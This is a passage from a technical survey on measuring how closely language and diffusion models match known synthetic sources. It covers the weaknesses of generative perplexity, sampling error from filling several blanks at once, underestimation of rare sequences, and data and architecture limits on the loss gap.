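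Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, apply the same identity as above, with the judge in place of the source. If the divergence from the judge stays the same, lowering the generator's entropy by δ nats per token multiplies the generative perplexity by e^−δ. A drop of 0.1 nats per token thus improves the score by almost 10 per cent without bringing the text closer to the judge's distribution. In their comparison of three diffusion models, varying the temperatures between 0.875 and 1 was enough to reverse the ranking.

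To guard against this, many papers also report the unigram entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over texts. This detects a generator that prints one word endlessly, but not the repeating generator for the two-symbol chain, whose symbol frequencies of 5/6 and 1/6 give 0.650 bits, the same as the source's.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a similar generator for English. It prints the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so the text is gibberish and every output is identical. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, better than 11 of the 12 trained models they tested, and its unigram entropy is 5.93 nats. Real web text has a perplexity of 17.1 and an entropy of 5.48 nats. On a corpus of single news sentences, a cycle of 64 tokens has a perplexity of 29.4, below the 56.9 of real sentences.

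The text doesn't have to be gibberish. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, chose one passage of real web text and copied it 512 times:

| Collection of 512 texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Different real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One real text, copied | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Different texts, each repeating its own opening half | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| 205 repetitive texts and 307 stitched from unrelated passages | 11.32 | 5.437 |

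The copied passage scores better than the real collection on both measures. In the last row, the repetitive texts have too little unigram entropy and the stitched ones have too much, so their average looks normal.

These failures have a geometric explanation. Each text's log-perplexity and unigram entropy define a point on a plane. For texts of equal length, a generator's result is the weighted average of the points for the texts it produces. Any such average is also a weighted average of at most three of those points, so, as Jiang and colleagues prove, for any generator there is one with no more than three texts that gets exactly the same result. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that two texts are enough for the best possible trade-offs, which lie on the edge of the region of possible results. Larger samples don't help,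 because they only estimate the same two averages more precisely. Franca and Tong point out that the problem also affects human readers and AI judges who rate one text at a time.

The proposed remedies differ in how much of the old score they keep. Pynadath and colleagues keep both measures but compare whole curves. They vary each model's temperature, plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and compare models at equal entropy or equal perplexity, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single choice of temperature. In their example, one model is best when compared at the unigram entropy of real text, and another is best when compared at the perplexity of real text. They acknowledge that the method relies on unigram entropy to rank models correctly by their true entropy, an assumption that can fail badly, as the copied passage shows.

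Franca and Tong add position-wise entropy, the average entropy of the tokens that appear at a given position across different texts. It is zero if all the texts are the same. For benchmarks that still require generative perplexity, they suggest dividing it by the exponential of the position-wise entropy, though they warn that rigid patterns across positions can also lower the adjusted score. The two-symbol chain shows that the adjusted score can miss such patterns. If the repeating generator starts each sequence at a random point in its cycle, every position is 0 with probability 5/6, so its position-wise entropy is 0.650 bits, again the same as the source's. The adjusted score, in bits, is 0.5575 − 0.650 = −0.0925 for both the generator and the source. Yet the generator can produce only twelve different sequences, so its entropy is at most 3.58 bits per sequence, however long the sequences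 are.

More thorough remedies compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. Franca and Tong's compression measure fits one text compressor to the real texts and another to the generated ones, then counts the extra bits each needs to encode the other's texts, which approximates both directions of the KL divergence. They report it alongside ratings by AI judges and several distances based on neural representations. The resulting ranking differs considerably from the ranking by generative perplexity. CoBit-M, the trained model with the lowest generative perplexity (19.3), comes last among the trained models on the distributional measures, while an ordinary left-to-right model with a perplexity of 35.3 has the best average rank.

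Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of texts within each of two collections with the average similarity of texts across them. It detects copying but is insensitive to rare faults. If a share ε of the output is bad and the rest is perfect, the discrepancy is at most 2ε², or 0.0002 when 1 per cent of the texts are bad. They therefore recommend separate checks for duplicates, repetition, invalid outputs and missing kinds of text.

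### Filling several blanks at once

A diffusion model's bad score may come from its sampling procedure rather than its network. A masked diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks. At each step, the network estimates the probabilities of the possible symbols for each blank, given the symbols already in place. The sampler then draws symbols for some of the blanks independently of one another, and the process repeats until no blanks remain. Errors can come from the network's probabilities or from the independent draws. A left-to-right model draws one symbol at a time, so its errors come only from the network's probabilities.

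Suppose the sampler fills two neighbouring positions of the two-symbol chain at once, before filling any others. Each position is 0 with probability 5/6, and we assume the network predicts this probability exactly.

| Pair | Probability in the source | Probability with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.750 | 0.694 |
| 01 | 0.083 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.139 |
| 11 | 0.083 | 0.028 |

The sampler switches between symbols too often and produces 11 only a third as often as it should. The KL divergence from the source to the sampler is 2 × 0.650 − 1.2075 = 0.0925 bits, where 0.650 bits is the entropy of a single symbol and 1.2075 bits is the entropy of a true pair. This difference between the sum of the single-symbol entropies and the joint entropy is called the total correlation.

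If the network also wrongly gives 0 a probability of 0.8 at each position, the error adds 0.0052 bits per position, bringing the total to 0.103 bits. Better training could remove only a tenth of that total. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) uses the same split between total correlation and error in the network's probabilities, and notes that the two are hard to separate on real language.

The sampling error disappears if the sampler fills one blank at a time, because the chain rule holds for any order of positions. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) defines the error for a general schedule as the expected divergence that remains when all the network's probabilities are exact. It confirms that this error is zero when the number of steps equals the sequence length. But filling one blank at a time gives up the speed that makes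 these models attractive.

Filling several blanks at once does less damage if they are far apart. In the chain, two positions with one blank between them have a total correlation of 0.016 bits, and positions five apart have less than 0.0001. For a first-order Markov chain, a sampler can avoid the error completely by filling the middle position first, then the middle of each half, then the middle of each quarter, and so on. At each step, the new positions are separated by symbols already in place, which makes them independent of one another. A sequence of 1,024 symbols takes 11 steps this way. *Walk fast but be careful* reports low errors with few steps for samplers that repeatedly halve the sequence like this. The method is not exact for natural language, which has longer-range dependence.

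*Query-Efficient Rejection Sampling for Parallel Masked Diffusion* (2026) proposes drawing symbols in parallel and then rejecting some of the results. In general, rejection sampling accepts each proposal with a probability proportional to its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. For the pair above, it always accepts 11, accepts 00 with probability 0.36, and accepts 01 or 10 with probability 0.2. The accepted pairs then have exactly the true distribution, but two thirds of the proposals are rejected.

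### Samplers with a perfect network

A known source lets us measure the sampling error of real samplers in isolation. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained network with exact probabilities, so any remaining error must come from the sampler.

They built their source from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, which they split into tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. They counted how often each token followed each other token and turned the counts into a first-order Markov chain. To keep the computation manageable, they kept only the 206 most common successors of each token. With probability 0.0001, the chain instead jumps to a token drawn from the overall frequencies. The probabilities for a blank depend only on the nearest known tokens on either side, and the forward–backward algorithm computes them exactly with one pass through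 the sequence in each direction.

Tang and colleagues tested four samplers:

- MDLM fills randomly chosen blanks and never changes them.
- SEDD treats the filling of each blank as a random jump, at a rate that depends on the token's probability.
- ReMDM can turn tokens back into blanks and fill them again.
- LLaDA proposes tokens for the blanks, keeps those with the highest probability and leaves the other positions blank.

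Each sampler produced 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 8 to 1,024 steps per sequence. Tang and colleagues computed the source-scored loss and a transition KL, which compares the observed frequencies of each token's successors with the source's probabilities. The transition KL equals the source-scored loss minus the entropy of the observed transitions, so it is a reverse KL restricted to neighbouring tokens. The table gives the results for two of the samplers in nats per token.

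| Steps | MDLM: source-scored loss | MDLM: transition KL | LLaDA: source-scored loss | LLaDA: transition KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.257 | 1.071 | 4.302 | 1.318 |
| 16 | 4.687 | 0.649 | 3.518 | 1.185 |
| 32 | 4.398 | 0.442 | 3.125 | 1.200 |
| 64 | 4.253 | 0.342 | 2.920 | 1.241 |
| 128 | 4.183 | 0.291 | 2.808 | 1.284 |
| 256 | 4.147 | 0.266 | 2.725 | 1.308 |
| 512 | 4.127 | 0.254 | 2.657 | 1.325 |
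| 1,024 | 4.116 | 0.247 | 2.595 | 1.332 |

For comparison, 512 sequences drawn directly from the source, one token at a time, had a source-scored loss of 4.118 and a transition KL of 0.245. The true divergence is zero, but the sequences contain only about 524,000 transitions, while the source has about 844,000 common ones, so the observed frequencies cannot closely match the source's probabilities. A perfect sampler should therefore get a transition KL of about 0.245 from a sample this size.

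MDLM's excess over this figure is 0.83 nats with 8 steps, 0.40 with 16 and 0.20 with 32, and continues to fall by about half or more with each further doubling. Random filling should produce this pattern, because the probability that two neighbouring blanks are filled in the same step is roughly one divided by the number of steps. With 8 steps, 8.5 per cent of the transitions are outside the 206 common successors, compared with 0.01 per cent for the source. SEDD and ReMDM are within 0.02 nats of MDLM on both measures throughout.

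Tang and colleagues conclude that the error of these three samplers disappears only as the number of steps approaches the sequence length. This matches their results, but it is not a general limit on parallel sampling, since the halving method would generate sequences from the same source in 11 steps without error.

With 8 steps, LLaDA has by far the best source-scored loss of the four samplers but the worst transition KL. From 16 steps on, its loss is below the 4.118 of exact sampling and keeps falling as the steps increase. A loss below that of exact sampling is the sign of lost variety. With 1,024 steps, its transitions have an entropy of 1.26 nats, compared with 3.87 for exact sampling. One of its sample texts contains "the same time, and the same time, and the same time".

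LLaDA fails even with one step per token because the chain rule makes the result exact only if the sampler chooses the position before it draws the symbol. Suppose a sampler instead draws a symbol for each of ten blanks in the two-symbol chain and keeps only the draw with the highest probability. A 0 has a probability of 5/6 and a 1 has 1/6, so the sampler keeps a 1 only if all ten draws are 1s, which happens about once in 60 million attempts rather than the correct one in six. Repeating this rule produces almost nothing but 0s, and more steps give the sampler more chances to discard the less likely symbols.

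Tang and colleagues suggest instead that LLaDA depends on the confidence of a trained network, which reflects knowledge of language that the exact probabilities of a Markov chain don't contain. LLaDA may well behave better with a trained network on real text. But for this source, no network could supply better probabilities than the exact ones, so the loss of variety must come from the rule for choosing positions.

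The same patterns appeared with a second source, a Markov chain over the 27 characters of Text8, a corpus of simplified text. Its transition table is small enough to estimate accurately, and exact sampling has a transition KL of 0.0026 nats. MDLM's transition KL falls from 0.110 nats with 8 steps to 0.0025 with 1,024. LLaDA's source-scored loss is higher than that of exact sampling with up to 64 steps and lower with 128 or more.

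The transition KL also has a weakness, because it covers only pairs of neighbours. The generator that repeats ten 0s and two 1s makes every transition as often as the two-symbol chain, so in a long sample its transition KL would be zero, although the true reverse KL is 0.5575 bits per symbol. In general, the entropy of the transitions is at least as high as the entropy rate of the output. Apart from the effect of limited counts, the transition KL is therefore a lower bound on the reverse KL per token, so it can reveal errors in a sampler but cannot rule them out.

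Tang and colleagues also used their source to test generative perplexity without diffusion. They generated text from the Markov chain one token at a time, sharpened the probabilities by a factor β (equivalent to a temperature of 1/β), and scored the text with GPT-2 Large. At β = 1, where the sampling is exact, the generative perplexity was 688.4, the worst score in the experiment, because GPT-2 Large was trained on real language and assigns low probability to text that follows only the statistics of token pairs. The perplexity fell steadily as β rose and reached 1.27 at β = 25, while the variety of three-token sequences collapsed.

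Sharpening the SEDD sampler had a similar effect. MAUVE, which compares generated and real texts by how they cluster in a language model's internal representation, detected the collapse by falling sharply. But it stayed high and almost constant across ReMDM variants and step counts with clearly different transition errors.

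## What an average gap hides

Two models with the same gap can be wrong in different places. The earlier flawed model of the two-symbol chain is correct after a 1, but after a 0 it gives another 0 a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Suppose a second model is correct after a 0, but after a 1 it gives a 0 a probability of 0.777 instead of 0.5. Both have a gap of 0.0441 bits per symbol. But 1s make up 17 per cent of the source's output, 29 per cent of the first model's and 11 per cent of the second's. After a 1, the first model gives the correct probability to nine more 1s in a row, while the second gives about 1/1,400 of it.

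With a known source, an experimenter can find such differences by checking each sequence separately. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, define the error on a sequence x as

error(x) = log Q(x) − log P(x)

The difference is negative if the model underestimates the sequence's probability. In one study, researchers used as their source a GPT-2-medium network that they had trained on 1.5 million web sentences and sampled at temperature 0.85. They trained LSTMs and GPT-2 models on a million sentences from this source, then scored another 500,000 with both the source and the models trained on it. They concluded that language models systematically underestimate the probability of sequences from the source, and do so more severely for rarer ones.

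### Average underestimation

Any imperfect model must underestimate log-probability on average over sequences drawn from the source. The average error, log Q(x) − log P(x), is minus the KL divergence, which is positive by Gibbs' inequality whenever the model Q differs from the source P. Large overestimates must also be rare, though large underestimates can be common. The average of Q(x)/P(x) over the same sequences is at most 1, so at most 1% of them can get 100 times their true probability or more.

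LeBrun and colleagues also found that the students underestimate most individual sequences. This is likely when the gap is large. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean −m nats, their variance has to be 2m for Q/P to average 1. The share of underestimated sequences is then Φ(√(m/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For m = 3.5 nats, it is 91 per cent. But a model can also overestimate most samples. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.9 and a model gives it 0.99, the model overestimates 90 per cent of the samples.

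The published perplexities suggest a gap of at least about that size. The GPT-2-medium student had a perplexity of 25.42 on new sentences, and a GPT-2-large student with 30 times the data had 21.32. No student can have a lower average loss than the source, so if these figures are exponentials of the average loss, the first student's gap is at least ln(25.42/21.32) = 0.176 nats per token, or 3.5 nats for a sentence of 20 tokens. LeBrun and colleagues do not report the source's perplexity on its sentences, which would have given the gap directly.

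### Rarer sequences

LeBrun and colleagues sorted the test sentences into bins by true probability and found that the average error grew faster and faster as sentences became rarer. This second conclusion is more informative because Gibbs' inequality does not require the error to grow with rarity. Some of the pattern comes from the binning, because rare sentences are usually long and errors add up over a sentence.

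Suppose a source produces strings of either 10 or 40 fair coin tosses, and a model always gives heads a probability of 0.6. The model makes the same mistake at every toss, with an average error of −0.029 bits. Its average error is therefore −0.29 bits on the short strings and −1.18 bits on the long ones. Because any particular long string is rarer than any particular short one, the model appears four times worse on rare strings.

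LeBrun and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the average error per token by the sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this product, so accumulation cannot be the whole explanation. But the test compares sentences of different lengths, and a long sentence may be harder for reasons other than its rarity. A cleaner test would compare rare and common sentences of the same length.

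Among sequences of the same length, a model can do either better or worse on the rarer ones. For sequences of 20 symbols that follow a 0, the 0.8 model of the two-symbol chain has an error of −3.40 bits if all 20 symbols are 0s and −2.06 bits if one symbol in the middle is a 1, so it does better on the rarer sequence. A model that used 0.95 instead of the true 0.9 would be too confident and would do worse on the rarer sequences. Its error would be +1.56 bits for all 0s, +0.40 bits with one 1 in the middle, and −0.75 bits with two separate 1s.

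The binned averages also leave open whether a student gives too little probability to rare sentences as a group. For any bin B,

average error in B = log [Q(B)/P(B)] − KL(P_B ‖ Q_B)

where P(B) and Q(B) are the total probabilities of the bin, and P_B and Q_B are the distributions within it. Suppose four rare sequences have a true probability of 0.025 each, and a model gives them 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The total is right, but the average error is −0.43 nats. A bin of rare sentences contains vastly more sentences than a bin of common ones, so a student has more ways to misallocate the probability within it. To measure Q(B) itself, the experimenter can generate sentences from the student, look up their true probabilities and count how many fall into each bin.

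More training data reduced the errors. LeBrun and colleagues trained further students on 60 successive sets of 500,000 new sentences, and perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6 for the GPT-2-medium student but only from 36.5 to 35.0 for the LSTM. They concluded that the error eventually levels off, because its relative change from one set to the next approached zero. However, the relative change would also approach zero if the error kept falling towards zero. The last set adds only 1.7 per cent to the data, so an error proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.3 would fall by only 0.5 per cent over that set.

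On the original training sentences, a GPT-2-medium student's error reached zero after about five passes through the data, for rare and common sentences alike. LeBrun and colleagues describe this as an almost perfect recovery of the true probabilities, but zero training error is a point on the way to memorisation. A student of this design could copy the source exactly, so at the lowest possible training loss it must give the training sentences at least their true probability on average. If it memorised the whole set, it would give each sentence a probability of about one in a million, whereas one sample sentence from the paper has a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

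They also varied the source's entropy by changing its temperature, and found smaller errors at higher temperatures for sentences of equal true probability. Length complicates this comparison too. The students' perplexities, 11.6 at temperature 0.70 and 291 at 1.15, suggest that a sentence with a log-probability of −60 nats has about 24 tokens at the lower temperature and 11 at the higher. The low-entropy student therefore has more than twice as many tokens over which to accumulate errors. Measuring errors per token would show whether low entropy itself makes a language harder to learn.

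### Ill-formed sequences

If a model underestimates the probability of some sequences, it must overestimate that of others. To find these, LeBrun and colleagues altered each test sentence 30 times in succession by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens at random. They computed the probability of each of the 15 million results under the source and under a GPT-2-medium student trained on 30 million sentences. Among sequences with the same true probability, the student underestimated the unaltered ones and overestimated the heavily altered ones. It also overestimated most strings of random tokens.

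Because the comparison holds the true probability fixed, rarity alone cannot explain the result. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that rarity differs from bad form, since a grammatical sentence can be improbable simply because few people would want to express its message.

The overestimated strings may still hold very little of the missing probability. Suppose a student raises the probability of every string of ten random tokens from e⁻²⁰⁰ to e⁻¹⁵⁰, an error of 50 nats on each. With a vocabulary of about 57,000 tokens, there are roughly e¹¹⁰ such strings, so together they receive only e⁻⁴⁰ of the student's probability. LeBrun and colleagues title this experiment "Where did the probability mass go?", but errors on individual strings cannot show where it went. Sampling the student's own output could, because strings with a substantial total probability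 would appear in the sample.

Even a small total may matter when a model generates long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a single rare token derails all later text, so output entropy rises at a rate proportional to the probability of producing such a token.

### A language of numbers

Ill-formed output is easier to identify when a language has strict rules. Ranga and colleagues used a language made up of the numbers from zero to two million written in English words, such as "one hundred and nine". They trained GPT-2-style models with 6.3 million parameters on samples equal to 10 per cent of the language. The share of malformed numbers in the output soon fell below 1 per cent, but further training did not eliminate them.

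They assigned the probabilities in several ways. In the linear distribution, a number's probability is proportional to its size. The binomial distribution is concentrated around one million. In the sine distributions, the probability of x is proportional to 1 + sin(2πx/T), which repeats every T numbers. The table gives their estimates of the KL divergence at the first and last checkpoints, computed with the biased estimator k₂ discussed earlier.

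| Distribution | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Sine, period 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Sine, period 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The uniform, linear and period-10 fits are good, though the divergence given for the uniform fit is probably too low. Ranga and colleagues cite a malformed-output rate of 0.5 per cent, which leaves 99.5 per cent of the probability for valid numbers. This alone makes the true divergence at least 0.005 nats.

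With a period of 10, the last word of a number is usually enough to determine its place in the cycle, and the model learned this. With a period of 3, the probability depends on the remainder after division by 3, which the last word does not determine. Since 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 all leave a remainder of 1, the sum of the other number words has the same remainder as the number itself. For 109, the sum is 1 + 9 = 10, which leaves 1. An automaton could keep a running sum modulo 3, which takes only three values, but the trained model did not learn this simple rule.

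Ranga and colleagues describe the result as a collapse to the uniform distribution. A uniform model would give numbers with remainder 2 about 7.5 times their true probability and numbers with remainder 1 about half of theirs. It would overestimate the rare sequences and underestimate the common ones, the opposite of what LeBrun and colleagues found. But its exact divergence would be 0.298 nats, or 0.211 on the estimator in the table. The reported 0.732 is much higher, so the trained model must have made other errors, perhaps by partly memorising its training numbers.

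The graphs of cumulative probability would not reveal this failure, because the uniform and period-3 distributions have almost the same total probability below any given number. The graphs also show a close fit for the binomial distribution, even though its estimated divergence is large. A few extreme errors could account for most of that estimate. The language has only 2,000,001 members, so calculating the exact error on each one was feasible.

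They also found that models gave too much probability to short numbers that occur inside many others, above all "one", and attribute this to a bias towards frequent substrings. The bias could arise from how a model predicts whether a number stops after "one". In the uniform distribution, 1,101,101 numbers begin with "one", so the probability that a number stops there is less than one in a million. At the end of a longer number, such as "two hundred and one", stopping after "one" is certain. If the model doesn't fully separate the two cases and gives stopping after an initial "one" a probability of 1 in 100,000, it overestimates the probability of the number one elevenfold. This adds less than 0.000004 nats to the gap, which is too little to notice in the average.

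### The most probable sequences

Kulikov and colleagues asked whether the most probable sequences, or modes, keep their ranks across four stages: the source, a sample from it, an LSTM trained on the sample, and the sequences that a decoder picks from the LSTM. The source was small enough that they could rank every possible sequence at each stage.

The mode recovery cost is how far down a later ranking one has to go to find all of the top k sequences of an earlier one. A perfect score is k. One misplaced sequence can determine the cost. If one of the source's top 200 has dropped to rank 90,000, the cost is at least 90,000, even if the other 199 are still in the top 200. The cost depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model that squared every sequence's true probability and rescaled the results would have a perfect cost but could still have a large gap.

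The experiment compared three versions of the source: the LSTM alone, the random weights alone and a mixture of the two. A sample of 500,000 training sequences recovered the modes of the random source best and those of the mixture worst. The way the random weights were drawn helps to explain this. It gives the k-th most probable sequence a probability of roughly 1/(16k), so the 200th appears about 150 times in the sample. The mixture flattens the random weights. If we ignore the LSTM's contribution, the mixture's 200th sequence appears only about 30 times, which makes its rank in the sample less certain.

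The effect of training depended on the source. On the random source, the trained LSTM memorised the sampled sequences and recovered the modes about as well as the sample did. On the LSTM source, it sometimes recovered them better than the sample did, because both networks favour short sequences. On the mixture, it did considerably worse than the sample. Kulikov and colleagues built the mixture because real text also combines general patterns with exceptions, but the exceptions in real text are probably less arbitrary than random weights.

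The last stage compared two decoders that each return 500 sequences. Beam search extends the most promising partial sequences at every step, while ancestral sampling draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Both missed more of the trained model's top sequences on the mixture than on the other sources, and sampling missed more than beam search. When the model was trained on 5 million sequences of the mixture, beam search found more of the source's top sequences than of the model's own. The sequences a decoder returns are therefore an unreliable guide to which sequences are most probable under the model.

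### Evidence since 2025

More recent experiments confirm that the average and the tail can move in opposite directions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure the share of the source's sequences to which a model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. They call this share the coverage profile, and lower is better. The KL divergence limits it only loosely. With a divergence of 1 nat per sequence, the share at N = 100 could be as high as 28 per cent or as low as zero.

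In one experiment, transformers were trained to find paths through two kinds of graph, which made up 90 and 10 per cent of the data. The source used one rule to choose paths through the common kind and the opposite rule for the rare kind, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. During training, the divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse.

A simplified version shows why. If the model gives each of the two candidate paths a probability of 1/2, its divergence is 1 bit, and no path gets less than half its true probability. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.469 bits, but the correct path for every rare graph gets only a tenth of its true probability. Someone who can draw several answers and check them may prefer the first model, despite its larger divergence.

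The training algorithm can also affect rare tokens separately from the average. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained small networks on a Markov chain with 2,048 tokens. Kar compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used algorithm that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A setting called β₂ controls how long Adam's memory of these sizes lasts. For tokens expected less than once in 20 training batches, Kar compared the model's average probability for each token with the token's frequency in the training data:

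| Training algorithm | KL divergence (nats) | Average log error on rare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.094 | −0.22 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 0.159 | −0.06 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.228 | −2.72 |

With the shorter memory, rare tokens received about a fifteenth of their proper probability. This measure compares a token's total predicted probability with its frequency, so Gibbs' inequality does not force it to be negative, as it does the average sequence error. Accuracy on rare tokens does not guarantee a small gap. In the table, Adam with the longer memory was the most accurate of the three on rare tokens but had a larger divergence than gradient descent.

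Other recent studies compare models with their training data because the true source is unknown. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of molecular graphs, the rank correlation between pattern frequencies in the generated graphs and those in the training data was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. Rare patterns have small, noisy counts, so some of this drop would appear even with a perfect model.

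*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, with counts of what followed each context in their training text. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly on 20 per cent of a sample chosen to include many repeated contexts. Some of the disagreement elsewhere is desirable, because a context that occurs only once has a single recorded continuation, and a good model should not treat that continuation as certain. But Izzo also found large errors on frequent contexts with many possible continuations, where the counts are more reliable.

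## Why trained models stay above the floor

Models can miss the floor by the same amount for different reasons. On the two-symbol chain, a model that predicts only the overall symbol frequencies has a gap of 0.0925 bits. A model that cannot see the preceding symbol can do no better. The one-layer transformer that Makkuva and colleagues analysed could reach the floor, but its training can get stuck at exactly this gap. A table of counts from a dozen symbols may be equally far off because the sample is too small. For some sources, computing a good prediction would take impractically long.

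With a known source, the experimenter can test for each cause by changing one condition:

| Change to the experiment | Cause, if the gap then disappears |
|---|---|
| Give the model more capacity or more context | The architecture could not express the source |
| Generate as much fresh training data as needed | The training set was too small |
| Start the training at weights that reproduce the source | Training failed to find a good solution |
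| Reveal hidden information, such as a random seed | The prediction was infeasible to compute |

The first test is the least conclusive, because a larger model may also be easier to train. Calculating what the architecture can do is better. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) proves that the lowest loss within any restricted family of predictors exceeds the entropy by the smallest expected KL divergence between the source and a member of the family. If someone can construct weights with a gap of zero, that minimum is zero, and the architecture is not the cause of a trained model's gap.

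### Sources an architecture cannot express

*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (Borenstein, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that applies to both recurrent networks and transformers. Both summarise the preceding symbols in a hidden state of D numbers. The output layer computes a score for each possible next symbol, called a logit, as a weighted sum of these numbers, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. To match a deterministic automaton, the network must produce one list of logits for each of the automaton's states. If these lists span R independent directions, a network with D below R cannot match the automaton exactly.

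Suppose a source has three symbols and two equally common states, with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the other. A model with two hidden numbers can represent both distributions. A model with one hidden number can do no better than about (0.752, 0.052, 0.197) in the first state and (0.052, 0.752, 0.197) in the second. This leaves it 0.070 bits per symbol above the floor, a gap that more data or training cannot remove.

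A large enough hidden state is necessary but not sufficient, because the network must also keep track of the automaton's state. Borenstein and colleagues cite a proof that recurrent networks with finite precision can represent every deterministic automaton. For the Even Process, where 1s come in pairs, Marzen and Crutchfield give a network with a single unit:

hₜ₊₁ = xₜ (1 − hₜ)

A 0 resets h to 0 and each 1 flips it, so h is 1 exactly when the next symbol must be a 1. An LSTM can imitate this unit, so any gap a trained LSTM has on the Even Process must come from the data or the training.

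Transformers have no running state to update, so the equivalent results are weaker. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data* constructs a transformer with M + 1 layers that approximates the best prediction from the last M symbols of a hidden Markov model. The error can be made as small as desired if the influence of old symbols fades. But the depth grows with M, and the theorem assumes every hidden state can emit every symbol, which excludes the Even Process.

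### How much data an efficient learner needs

The cost of limited data has a simple benchmark. For a Markov chain, a learner that estimates the transition table efficiently from n training symbols has an expected gap of about

(free parameters) / (2n) nats per symbol

A first-order chain with k symbols has k rows with k − 1 free probabilities each. Row i is in use for a share πᵢ of the time, so the training sequence contains about nπᵢ examples of it. Estimating k − 1 free probabilities from m examples costs an expected divergence of about (k − 1)/(2m) nats. Weighting each row by its share gives

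Σᵢ πᵢ × (k − 1)/(2nπᵢ) = k(k − 1)/(2n)

The shares cancel because errors in a rare row are larger but matter less often.

A first-order chain over 10 symbols has 90 free parameters, so 10,000 training symbols give an expected gap of 90/20,000 = 0.0045 nats, or 0.0065 bits. If a neural network trained on the same data has a gap of 0.05 nats, limited data explains less than a tenth of it. A chain of order 5 has 900,000 free parameters, so the same expected gap requires 100 million training symbols.

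We can check the formula on the coin of unknown bias from an earlier section. The coin has one parameter, so after 100 tosses the formula predicts an excess of 1/200 nats, or 0.0072 bits. The exact floor for the next toss was 0.728 bits, 0.007 above the limit of 0.721.

The training loss also helps identify the cause. A table fitted to the training data has a lower loss on that data than the source's own probabilities, by about the same (free parameters)/(2n), because it also fits chance patterns in the sample. If a network's training loss is below the source's loss on the same data, the network is fitting chance patterns too, and more data should help. If its training loss is above the source's, it has not fully fitted even the data it has, so the architecture or the training needs improvement.

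The benchmark assumes that the training sequence visits every context many times. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) proves that, for the hardest chain at each sample size n, the expected gap shrinks no faster than log log n / n, which is slightly slower than 1/n. Such chains have contexts so rare that the learner may have seen them only once or twice. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) obtains an upper bound from the total excess loss of a learner that predicts each symbol before seeing it. If the excess at step t is (free parameters)/(2t), the total grows with the logarithm of n, so the average per symbol is larger than the excess at the last step. According to *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024), hidden Markov models need an extra term in this bound, because a learner restricted to recent symbols also loses information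 about the state.

The parameters in the formula are those of the source, not the network's weights. A learner with more information about the source built in has fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of states, one from each of two independent eight-symbol chains. A learner with this structure built in has two tables to estimate, with 112 free parameters in total. A learner that treats the source as an ordinary 64-symbol chain has 4,032 and needs 36 times as much data to reach the same gap.

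### Small automata, and the missing 50 per cent

Marzen and Crutchfield's 2019 experiment seems to show trained networks failing on very simple sources. They generated 5,000 binary symbols from each of 1,755 deterministic automata with at most four states, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They compared three predictors with the exact optimum:

- Logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of the last k symbols, with k from 1 to 10.
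- A reservoir computer feeds the symbols into a recurrent network with fixed random weights and trains only the output layer.
- An LSTM trains all its weights.

The abstract reports that each method can fall short of the best possible accuracy by as much as 50 per cent, while the text gives an average shortfall of roughly 5 per cent and maxima well below 50 per cent. The figures differ because they cover different sets of models. The 50 per cent is the worst result among all individual models, including those of an unsuitable size. The average covers trained models of all sizes. The lower maxima are for the worst automaton, with the best model size chosen for each automaton.

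The results are less clear-cut in the 2022 journal version, which covers 798 automata, adds penalties on large weights and uses a validation set to choose how strong the penalties are. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the best possible accuracy in each version, as a percentage of that maximum.

| Predictor | 2019: average | 2019: worst at best size | 2022: average | 2022: worst at best size |
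|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.5 | 27.3 | 4.2 | 25.5 |
| Reservoir computer | 4.0 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| LSTM | 3.9 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 50 |

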